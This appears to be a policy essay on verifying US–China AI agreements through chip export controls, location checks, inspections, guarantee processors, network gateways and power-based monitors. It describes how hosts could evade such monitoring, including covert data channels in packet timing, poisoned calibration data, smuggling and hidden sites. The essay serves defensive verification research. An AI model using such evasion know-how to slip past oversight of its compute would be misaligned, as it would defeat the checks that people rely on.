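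According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute counts as "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates almost 16,000, so about 760 would reach the threshold.

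Linked data centres count together towards the threshold. Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

To comply with this rule, a data centre has to know who its large customers are, who owns them and how much compute they use. Tang reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users. An inspector checking a limit on training runs would want much the same records, which under this rule help determine whether a customer can keep renting. A host can see how readily the same information serves both purposes, even though Washington has made no promise about verification data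 that this use would break.

Who wrote the rule may matter even more. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent runs the Treasury and has led the American side of the AI talks. If Chinese negotiators gave his team a count of their chips, they would be giving it to the department that helped write the latest chip restriction.

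The next day, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of having "abused export controls" and departed from the consensus between the two leaders (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also called for consultation.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent announced the understanding on military AI the next day. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), was warm and reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". These outcomes count against the broad claim that export controls make all cooperation on AI safety impossible. They are much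 weaker evidence about verification, because the meeting could succeed without either country opening a data centre to the other.

### Keeping the talks separate

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes regular exchanges between technical experts on a short list of dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI help with making weapons. Any talks about export controls would proceed separately, to protect the safety talks.

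They want the separation to work both ways, so that Washington would not use the safety talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models either. For example, they advise against pressing China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Beijing would see such pressure as an indirect attempt to hold back its AI industry.

Some people who want stricter controls also support separate talks. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tighter restrictions on China and also wants a dialogue "narrowly focused on AI safety issues". But McGuire hopes for agreements that would somewhat constrain AI development in both countries, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the dialogue to be a negotiation. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each government adopts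 safety measures for its own reasons, whatever the other does.

Parallel action needs no verification, because neither side's restraint depends on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore avoid the problem of shared tools largely by leaving out the agreements that would need them. This is sensible for a first round of talks but wouldn't help with the kind of agreement McGuire has in mind. If the two countries agreed to limit training runs, they would have to separate the equipment, staff and records as well as the agendas.

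Even separate agendas may be hard to maintain. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that the 2024 talks in Geneva drifted into political and trade disputes, which they blame on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. With Bessent responsible for both trade and AI, something similar could easily happen again.

### Inspectors, cameras and power meters

Another response to the sceptics is to verify agreements without relying on functions in the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates halting the development of the most powerful AI, describes several such methods in its *Summary* of a 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. International inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and leave cameras behind. MIRI compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaty and thinks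 it could begin "almost immediately with current technology" if governments granted access.

By contrast, MIRI thinks chip-based location checks still need better protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers. It doesn't rule out chip-based tools and would like more research on them. But for now, the low-tech methods may be less threatening to the host and harder for a state to fool.

Satellites can help inspectors decide where to look. A large data centre needs big buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity, and much of this infrastructure is visible from above. Arms-control negotiators count satellites among "national technical means", a state's own tools for monitoring other countries remotely, without access to their sites. But satellites can't count the chips inside a building, and a small cluster in an ordinary warehouse might not attract attention.

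An inspector can use power data to calculate the maximum number of chips a site can run. Suppose each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The 29,000 chips in the earlier 100-day training run example would then need about 44 megawatts. If a site's only supply line delivers 10 megawatts, it can power at most about 6,700 of these chips, which would take more than 14 months to finish the same run. The inspector would have to check for other lines and generators, and recalculate the limit if more efficient chips became available.

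Power use and network traffic can also provide clues about whether chips are training a model or answering users. MIRI suggests that inspectors could first observe samples of innocent work to learn its usual patterns, but warns that such indirect methods are hard to protect against deception. Close monitoring of large data centres would also give cheats a reason to spread a training run over many small ones.

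Cameras and power meters can't disable a chip, and they work regardless of who made it, so the sceptics' objection about dependence doesn't apply to them, but the objection about side information still does. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* includes an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, so serial numbers from Chinese data centres would interest American investigators. Inspectors could count chips without recording the numbers, but the host might then find it easier to move undeclared chips to a site the inspectors had already visited.

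### Replies to the sceptics

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that location checks are much more limited than Beijing suggests. CAIS Action Fund claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, but the clause the group quotes doesn't prohibit them. The group makes a better technical argument, that the software for timed replies could run separately from the chip's main work, without seeing the models or data, and would have no way to slow the chip down.

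CAIS Action Fund also points out that companies already collect more revealing information than location, including power readings that "could reveal AI training schedules". This is a fair objection to treating location checks as uniquely invasive, but it may not reassure a Chinese host, who could reasonably conclude that the existing monitoring is the bigger problem.

Another reply is that Beijing's complaint serves its policy of replacing foreign chips with Chinese ones. Ten days before the H20 summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned of backdoors in foreign technology and suggested domestic chips for sensitive posts, according to Geopolitechs. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the regulator that had summoned Nvidia told Alibaba and other companies to cancel their orders for a different Nvidia chip,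 the RTX Pro 6000D. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, so they were apparently less worried about the risks than their government.

Bessent gave a similar explanation in November 2026 for why China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence. He told CNBC that the Chinese were trying to build "their own chip stack", AsiaOne reported. Bessent has an obvious interest in this explanation, and American officials may have contributed to Chinese buyers' reluctance. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that selling it would help limit the growth of Huawei, China's leading AI chip company.

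Beijing's security fear may be sincere even if it also has an industrial motive. Either motive would give a government good reason to build up its own chip industry and to talk about remote shutdowns. Which motive is stronger matters to negotiators. If it is fear, removing every means of remote control might be enough for Beijing to accept a check. If it is mainly industrial policy, redesigning American chips will achieve little, and negotiators would do better to work on checks that Chinese-made chips can also pass.

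## The case for building on export-control tools

No AI agreement yet needs verifying, so few people have a reason to pay for verification equipment, but governments are reluctant to negotiate an agreement they cannot check. In the hopeful view, the US government's wish to catch smugglers could break this deadlock by getting much of the equipment built anyway.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the clearest case for building on export-control tools. It treats export-control enforcement as a promising early use for security functions in chips, and international agreements on large-scale training as a later one. Negotiators could then consider promises that nobody can check today. CNAS adds that once the functions are in the chips, governments "need not" use them immediately.

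Rehman argues more narrowly that the Chip Security Act's optional record of chip locations and users should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that location checks could also help countries cooperate to keep advanced hardware away from terrorists and rogue states. That would be easier than getting the United States and China to check each other, because both would be monitoring third parties.

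Many supporters of the tools do not have international agreements in mind. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* bases its case on smuggling, human rights, China's military and American competitiveness. It never mentions agreements, although the group is the policy arm of the Center for AI Safety. IAPS also bases its case mostly on export enforcement. Tools that satisfy these supporters could still need a lot of work before a rival state would accept them.

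### Money, legal powers and urgency

Export controls have already produced one working system, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia would probably have had no commercial reason to build it for a treaty that doesn't exist.

CNAS would use the same incentive deliberately. It proposes "advance export market commitments", in which the government promises chip companies access to foreign markets if they build specified security features. The idea comes from vaccine policy, where governments have guaranteed a market for vaccines before anyone had developed them. CNAS thinks the promise could motivate companies to build the features without public money, because export restrictions cost them so much revenue.

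The public funding available is modest. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to require the equivalent of 10 more BIS staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, so the $12 million cost covers administration rather than engineering.

Simple location checks need little further investment. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. Two governments that wanted an agreement could easily afford that themselves. Making chips that can resist an attacker with physical access is harder, and CNAS estimates that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to build the necessary protections. Export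 controls could therefore help most by giving Nvidia and its competitors a reason to assign engineers to that work now.

The legal powers also already exist. Burga points out in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS attach conditions to export licences. BIS set a precedent in 2016 when it exempted sensitive data from its normal restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard.

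But these powers cover only part of what an agreement would need. Huizenga's June text excludes chips in the United States, where many of the largest clusters are. US export law also cannot make Huawei put a tracking function in the chips it sells in China. The text would also let the commerce secretary waive the requirements under certain conditions, one of which is that they place an "undue burden" on American competitiveness. China could hardly rely on a check that Washington could waive for that reason.

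### Which parts could transfer

An inspector and an export-control official would both want a list of chips, a way to identify each one, and servers to time the chips' replies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a chip registry as a building block for an agreement. Owners would have to register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator and update the entry after every sale. The registry IAPS envisions for catching smugglers would hold much the same information: each chip's identifier, its buyer and where it is in use.

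Timing a signed reply would work the same way for compute verification as for export controls. Trusting the signature is harder, because the verifier relies on the manufacturer to certify that a public key belongs to a genuine chip. If Chinese inspectors were checking American data centres, they would have to trust that Nvidia hadn't given two chips the same identity, which would let one answer the checks while the other ran somewhere else. A Chinese manufacturer could deceive American inspectors in the same way.

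A landmark's operator could also misreport the timings, and whoever approves firmware updates could change what the chip does. An agreement could keep the technology for all of these functions but would need to put them under different control:

| Part of the export-control system | Under an agreement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timing method, audit procedures and test results | Keep unchanged | They work the same way for any inspector |
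| Chip registry | New owner | It would have to include chips in the United States and Chinese-made chips, and BIS could not be its only keeper |
| Landmark servers | New owner | The operator could misreport or withhold readings |
| Identity certificates and firmware updates | New owner, or joint approval | One side could issue false identities or add functions |
| Reports to BIS, and use of readings in licensing | Remove | They turn a compliance check into a means of denial |
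| Operating licences that one side can refuse to renew | Remove | One side could stop the other's chips |
| Exemption for chips in the United States | Remove | Only one side would face checks |

The operating licence is the most awkward of these because it is central to CNAS's design. A security module would block any chip that lacked valid firmware or, where required, a current licence. CNAS stresses that this needs no secret monitoring or insecure backdoor. But a host mainly fears that a foreign government can stop its chips, and being open about the off-switch does little to reduce that fear. The parties could agree to share control of the licences, but they would then have to design a joint penalty system rather than adopting an American one.

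Washington may also find it difficult to change the owner. BIS would still need to catch smugglers after an agreement, so it would probably want to keep its own registry and landmarks. A chip can reply to servers run by a joint body and by an American agency, but the host would then gain little from the joint body's secrecy. For chips in China, the United States might have to give up its own checks as part of the deal.

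### What field use can teach

Supporters also hope that years of ordinary use will expose faults before a treaty depends on the tools. CNAS proposes starting with users who have little reason to tamper with chips, then moving to those who would cheat only if they could hide it, and finally to those who would cheat openly. Licences would depend on each country's risks and the chip's security features. Meanwhile, the government would pay outside researchers to look for weaknesses, perhaps starting with a public prize for breaking the security of existing chips.

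The early versions could be fairly basic. CNAS suggests firmware updates for chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling, followed by chips that show permanent evidence of tampering. Inspectors could check for that evidence on occasional visits. Chips that prevent tampering would come later and make visits less necessary.

Field use would be especially good for measuring false alarms. Suppose network problems cause 2% of chips that are where they should be to fail a monthly location check. A country with a million chips would then have 20,000 failures a month even if it hadn't moved any of them. Inspectors new to the system might mistake these for a huge violation, but with several years of records they would know what failures to expect.

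Evasion is much harder to learn about in this way because a smuggler who defeats the check has good reason to keep quiet. Paying researchers to report weaknesses helps. But export controls also set a lower standard than a treaty might. Avellar argues that an export check that can be evaded can still be valuable if it makes evasion more costly. Suppose officials track a million exported chips and lose 29,000. They have kept 97% where they belong, a very good result for export enforcement. But 29,000 chips were enough for the 100-day training run in the earlier example, so the same result could mean complete failure for an agreement that bans such runs.

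The opponents would be different too. Burga would not rely on security features to allow exports to China or Russia, because a determined state might get around them. That is sensible export policy, but the trials would then not test the features against the opponent that matters most for a treaty. CNAS's stages could eventually include exports to China, if Washington and Beijing both allowed the sales.

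### More checks in return for more chips

CAIS Action Fund argues that BIS faces an "impossible choice". If it restricts exports broadly, foreign customers may buy Chinese chips instead, but if it approves more exports, more chips will end up with smugglers. Reliable location checks would let officials approve sales to countries they now consider too risky. IAPS also thinks the checks could reduce the need for bans on whole countries.

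Burga worked out a detailed version in 2025. At the time, a company in a partly restricted country could import the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without a licence. Burga proposed cutting this limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 uncertified chips in a year would then have needed 50 shell companies instead of six. The 1,700 limit came from a Biden-era rule that Trump has since scrapped, but BIS could apply the same idea to other restrictions.

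In Congress, Huizenga's June text includes a request for any recommendations to relax restrictions on where companies can send chips that have security mechanisms. The 2025 draft was more explicit, referring to "larger shipments" to more partners. Neither text guarantees that exports would rise, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to increase the number of licences that BIS denies. Exports and denials could both rise if BIS opened new markets while refusing more of the suspicious applications.

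This proposal would improve the reputation of location checks by giving hosts something in return. A Malaysian data centre that gets more chips because it accepts checks has a reason to keep the checks working. The offer would do less for a US–China agreement if China weren't eligible. CNAS is more flexible than Burga on this point and suggests that Washington could make it easier for lower-risk customers in China to get licences.

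The United States has tried something similar with the H200, although location checks are not central to the deal. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that BIS began considering H200 sales to China case by case in January 2026. Licences require companies to identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. Beijing has reportedly approved some imports only on the condition that buyers also purchase Chinese chips. So a supplier can offer access in return for monitoring, but the offer is less attractive to a government that wants to stop depending on the supplier.

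### Can early choices be undone?

Critics of the stepping-stone approach worry that a tool's first use will determine how people see it later. CSIS warns that tracking requirements could make American chips look like instruments of US regulation abroad. It notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worry that the US could control it through its software. A rival government will have stronger doubts than these friendly ones.

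Supporters can reply that most of the first generation would be easy to change. Huizenga's June text would not direct the secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. Engineers could therefore replace much of the system through software, while negotiators could transfer the landmarks to a new operator and write new rules for the data. CNAS presents this flexibility as an advantage and envisions applying changes in export rules to chips through "a simple software update".

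The same flexibility would worry a host, because if one administration can make a tool less intrusive with an update, the next can reverse the change. The reply works only if the agreement makes later changes difficult, for example by requiring both sides to approve new firmware.

Some things would also be slow or impossible to change. If BIS had recorded the location of every exported chip for three years, it would still know those locations after a new data rule took effect. Identity keys that a manufacturer builds permanently into the hardware would last as long as the chips. Suppose a country buys 3 million chips a year and uses each for five years, so it has 15 million in service. Two years after a switch to jointly approved keys, only 6 million chips, or 40%, would have them.

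Some of the reputational damage has already happened. China's regulator objected to tracking in 2025, before any law required it, so delaying the Chip Security Act wouldn't restore the regulator's trust. Tracking could still reduce that trust further, particularly if BIS used location records to cut off Chinese customers. There is a good case for limiting the detail in those records from the start, because an official who only needs to know that a chip is outside China doesn't need its exact address.

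Another option is to design for international use from the beginning. Onni Aarne, who had earlier contributed to the CNAS report, and James Petrie take this approach in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They propose a processor that would produce verifiable claims about an AI chip's behaviour, and they see its most distinctive advantages in international governance.

### Export controls as bargaining leverage

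In the hopeful view, export controls could also give China a reason to accept limits on its AI industry. It may have little reason to do so while it thinks it can catch up. A 2024 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment describes a "strategy of leverage", in which Washington uses AI exports to win concessions. Supporters of this strategy include people who want international AI safety standards.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire calls instead for a "maximum pressure" campaign. Writing before the Beijing summit in May 2026, McGuire estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States in AI and thought tighter controls could extend the gap to 18 or 24 months. McGuire also expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year. If Beijing believed the gap was wide and growing, McGuire argued, it might accept limits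 on its own AI in exchange for even modest limits on American AI.

These are different kinds of leverage. Carnegie's strategy is to offer exports in return for something, whereas McGuire doesn't want the safety talks to cover export controls at all. McGuire also thinks any agreement made under current conditions would be "impossible to verify", and expects China to comply later because it would fear detection and reprisal by a United States with superior AI. This is an argument for keeping chips from China, but it does little to support the claim that export-control tools can verify an agreement.

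McGuire's historical example doesn't fit the pressure campaign very well either. In McGuire's account, US–Soviet nuclear talks made no substantive progress until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the first two agreements followed within nine months. Both sides agreed because the crisis had frightened them, not because the American lead was growing. McGuire reasonably objects to waiting for a similar AI crisis, but that doesn't show that pressure would have the same effect. If the United States were two years ahead, it might also see less reason to limit its own companies, and then it would have little to offer China.

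Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips may not remain a reliable source of leverage. Smuggling is reportedly widespread, developers are learning to do more with less computing power, and countries can benefit from using smaller models widely even if they don't build the best ones. The paper cites DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a competitive model much more cheaply than its American rivals despite the controls.

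But controls can hurt China without stopping its progress. Chatham House accepts that they appear to limit Chinese companies' computing resources. American companies can also use more efficient methods, and they can run them on far more chips. McGuire reports that Chinese companies and government leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI development, so Beijing would probably value relief from them.

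Chatham House's complaint that Washington is inconsistent weakens the case for leverage more. Trump scrapped Biden's main chip rule and relaxed controls on some advanced chips, while Congress pushed for tighter ones. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the measures headed for the defence bill, would ban the sale to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. A president may find it harder to trade away a restriction that Congress has written into law.

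Suppose Beijing values relief from the controls at 30 units and thinks a limit on training would set it back 20. It should accept the trade only if it thinks Washington has more than a two-thirds chance of delivering the relief and not taking it back. Tightening the controls might make relief worth more, but each unexplained change of policy makes the promise less believable.

The leverage may also shrink over time. Tang and Tran warn that each new layer of monitoring could shorten the period in which China depends on American technology. China can apply pressure too. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, published in the University of California San Diego's China Focus, notes that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more revenue from China than from the United States.

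The 2026 talks don't show whether pressure works. Washington loosened restrictions on H200 sales in January and tightened those on remote access in November, and Trump and Xi continued to meet. People who favour pressure and people who favour concessions can both cite the results as support.

Harsher export controls give Beijing more reason to want a deal, but also more reason to suspect American monitoring. Washington doesn't need the monitoring tools for leverage, because it already has leverage from refusing to sell chips. It could keep its sales restrictions to bargain with and let a body it doesn't control run the checks.

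## The case for equipment that both sides build and inspect

The third view is that the two governments will not trust each other's motives, so verification should depend less on those motives. If American and Chinese engineers can both examine a monitoring device and watch everything it sends out, neither side has to rely on the other's assurances about what the device does. The fact that Washington first wanted similar devices for export controls would then matter less.

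Researchers from both countries have begun to study this together. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by 12 Chinese and Western authors. The paper examines how governments could turn broad goals into specific claims that others can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight (such as an inspector's visit to a data centre), proof (such as a cryptographic certificate of what a computer did) and infrastructure (such as a monitor on a data centre's network cables).

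The paper also considers how to make verification research trustworthy to both countries. If Americans alone designed and tested a device, Chinese engineers might need years to repeat the work and could still suspect that they had missed something. In joint research, both sides could look for faults while the design was still easy to change. Shih and colleagues describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity and call for more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and companies.

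Technical evidence has other supporters in China. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, points out in the August 2026 article *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that well-designed systems can record which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, in a form that reveals any tampering. Dong adds that developers need not be the only ones to hold these records. Support for such records falls short of support for foreign equipment in Chinese data centres, but it gives negotiators a starting point.

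### A second processor beside the AI chip

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research agency ARIA. They note that a trusted third party could solve the problem by inspecting everything and telling each state only whether the other had complied. Since the major powers are unlikely to agree on such a body, the report proposes building a device that can do the same job.

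Engineers would seal each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor. It could therefore measure what the AI chip was doing, encrypt the chip's data and sign statements about its work.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a company uses 10,000 chips for a run of 6 × 10²⁵. Each guarantee processor counts about 6 × 10²¹ operations on its own chip. The processors send each other their signed counts, add them up and give the inspector a single signed statement that the total was below the limit. The inspector doesn't learn the exact total or how the company divided the work. Nuclear inspectors have similarly used information barriers, which show only an agreed result.

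The enclosure protects both chips from physical interference. If someone tries to open it, a detection system erases the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the statements. Without that key, the device can't produce valid statements, so an inspector would notice. The detection system could also burn out microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues would keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A host might still lose chips to a false alarm, for example if a technician dropped a server.

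The design of the guarantee processor would be public, so engineers from any country could look for weaknesses. Because a published design doesn't prove that a factory followed it, all the parties would also need to monitor the supply chain for the processors and enclosures. They might have to worry less about the AI chip, because it could communicate with the outside world only through a processor that both sides had examined.

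In its simplest form, the device only verifies claims. The parties could also install rules, such as one that stops a large training run unless the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities along the way. The chip's owner alone could control changes to these rules, or changes could require agreement among a group of states.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might have to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, and block the AI chip if it doesn't. This would spread security fixes and new rules quickly. Like the expiring licences described earlier, it would also let someone stop the chips by withholding an update. How dangerous that is depends on who holds the update keys. The report lists "irrevocably allowed workloads" as a possible basic rule, which could reassure a host that some uses would always be available. For full protection, the rule would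 have to hold even when a chip had missed an update.

This approach doesn't entirely avoid the politics of export controls. Petrie and colleagues expect US export controls and companies' wish to protect their models from theft to drive much of the early development, with international control coming later. So even the flexHEG might depend on the kind of funding that supporters of the second view have in mind.

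### Recording what enters and leaves

A flexHEG has to be built into the hardware from the start or enclose it, so it would spread slowly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could be retrofitted to existing data centres with 100,000 chips or more. The reasoning is that secret computing is of little use to a cheat who cannot get the results out of the building.

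Every cable between the data centre and the outside world would run through a gateway device, which would compute a hash of the data passing through it. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if the data changes even slightly, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it. The inspector would receive the hashes and record when they arrived, while the host would keep the data.

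The inspector can later pick some of the hashes and demand a check of the data behind them. If the host supplies altered data, the hashes won't match. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the host has to settle on one version of the data before it knows which parts the inspector will ask about.

A host could try to hide messages in how it sends data. It can fill some fields in network packets fairly freely, and the pauses between packets can also carry a code. The gateway therefore overwrites those fields and changes the timing. Some of the new values have to be random, or outsiders could predict them and hijack a connection, but neither side can let the other choose them.

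The solution is a coin-flip protocol. In a typical version, each side picks a secret number and sends the other side a hash of that number. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly.

The host also needs to know that the gateway isn't sending the inspector more than hashes. Cankaya and colleagues put an optical splitter on the line to the inspector. The splitter is a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre into two copies, one for the inspector and one for the host, who can recompute the hashes and check that the line carries nothing else. It has no software or transistors, so both sides can examine it fairly easily. *If you can't trust then verify* explains the appeal of this design. Rivals can agree to physical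 inspection, but they probably won't agree on a chip that both trust, although each may trust chips made at home.

The gateway has a different weakness from a remote off-switch. All the data centre's traffic passes through it, so a faulty or hostile gateway could cut the site off from its customers. The host's technicians could bypass it, however, because it would be in the host's own building. That would openly break the agreement, but the chips would keep working.

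Cankaya and colleagues leave several tasks to other measures. Guards, cameras or sensors would have to ensure there were no hidden cables or radios. Their system doesn't control messages hidden in users' questions, and it doesn't directly stop secret computing inside the building. The team is working on further monitors for the links between chips, which could capture some of the computation itself.

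The gateway also does nothing about data centres that the host hasn't declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think finding hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training runs came to need fewer chips. They cite work by the research group Epoch AI that located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though Epoch looked only for large sites. Satellites may miss facilities below about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Jointly built monitors can verify the work of declared chips, but inspectors would still need chip records, satellites and informants to find undeclared ones.

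### Re-running random samples

Matching hashes show that the host hasn't altered its records, but the records might have been false from the start. A host could train a forbidden model and record the time as ordinary customer service. To catch this, an inspector can have a separate computer repeat some of the recorded work. Given the same question, the same model should produce practically the same answer as the one in the record.

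Repeating all of the host's work would take about as much computing as the original, so the inspector checks a random sample. Suppose the host's records are divided into segments, each covering one minute of work on one server, and 1% of them are falsified to conceal forbidden work. If the inspector checks 300 random segments, the chance that none of them is false is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment.

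If a fraction p of the segments is false, k random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The total number of segments makes almost no difference, so 300 checks would be as effective for a site with a billion segments as for one with a million. Smaller violations take more checks to detect. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would catch at least one with 96% probability.

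Large training runs are easier to catch. The 100-day run in the earlier example needed 29,000 chips. At a site with 100,000 chips, the run would use about 8% of a year's computing time, and 37 random checks would have a 95% chance of hitting part of it.

These figures assume that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposed it only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of catching a 1% violation, and the inspector would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

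Re-running an honest computation can also give results that don't match exactly, because AI chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different totals. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that allows for this, designed for customers of commercial AI services. The provider divides the computation into blocks and commits to hashes of the data at the start and end of each. The customer re-runs chosen blocks in secure hardware, uses the hashes to check that the data is unchanged, and accepts small numerical differences within a set tolerance.

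But a cheating host can hide information within the tolerance. Suppose a data centre produces 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and the host can choose between two acceptable tokens once in every 100. Each choice can carry one hidden bit, so the site could leak 100,000 bits a second. Leaking a one-terabyte model would take about two and a half years, but a page of research results would take less than a second. Tight tolerances can therefore prevent the theft of a large secret model, but they may not prevent someone from sending a short message about what a secret experiment found.

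The inspector also needs somewhere to re-run the work. The records contain the host's models and its customers' data, so the host won't want to send them to an American laboratory. But the inspector won't trust a result from a computer that the host controls. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led by researchers at the University of Oxford, describes a system that combines monitoring hardware built for narrow purposes with a data centre that both sides have verified.

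*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that builds on the same ideas as the gateway, would make this facility easier to trust by dividing its work between two kinds of hardware. Fast AI chips, which nobody would need to trust, would do the re-running in an isolated room. Simpler devices would compute the hashes, compare the results and control what left the room. Each side would rely only on its own devices. The host's data would never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form.

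### What researchers have tested

The best measurements so far come from a sensor outside the chip. Software cannot make a chip compute without using power, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The study tested MIRI's suggestion that inspectors first learn the usual patterns of innocent work. Its monitoring software learned the patterns of the chip's permitted activity, which was answering users or standing idle, and flagged anything different.

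On the test day, Kimpson alternated permitted work with 188 episodes of hidden training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. In separate tests, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training disguised in other ways, such as by varying its timing or running it alongside permitted work.

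Kimpson's monitor learned without any examples of cheating. In two other 2026 studies, which Kimpson cites, software used labelled examples to learn to recognise training, and reached 97% and 98% accuracy. But when the training was disguised in unfamiliar ways, detection fell to 43% in one study and as low as 48% in the other, although a second test in the latter restored it to at least 98%. Inspectors cannot anticipate every disguise, so teaching a monitor to recognise permitted work seems safer.

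The experiment was still much easier than monitoring a real data centre. It used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the simulated cheat didn't adapt to the monitor. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single false alarm gives only a very rough rate, but at that rate, 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before reacting.

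The host could also spoil the recordings used to set up the monitor. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Accidental gaps in the recordings are easier to notice. A monitor set up without recordings of an idle chip raised an alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips were doing during the first recordings.

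Work on the other methods is moving from design to construction. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes two projects under way in mid-2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, was building a pilot that combined network monitors and re-running on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was testing verification methods on H100 servers against a government-funded red team, a group that tries to defeat them. The red team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make the test more informative than a company's own demonstration. Amodo gives no detection rates for either project.

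Cryptographic proofs could eventually make re-running unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the private data in it. Anyone can check the proof, so the inspector doesn't have to trust the host's chips. Slowness has held these proofs back. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described the best proofs for large language models as thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

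Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents FlashProve, a newer system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They would be good evidence about the answers a data centre reported, but an inspector would still need to account for the rest of its computing time.

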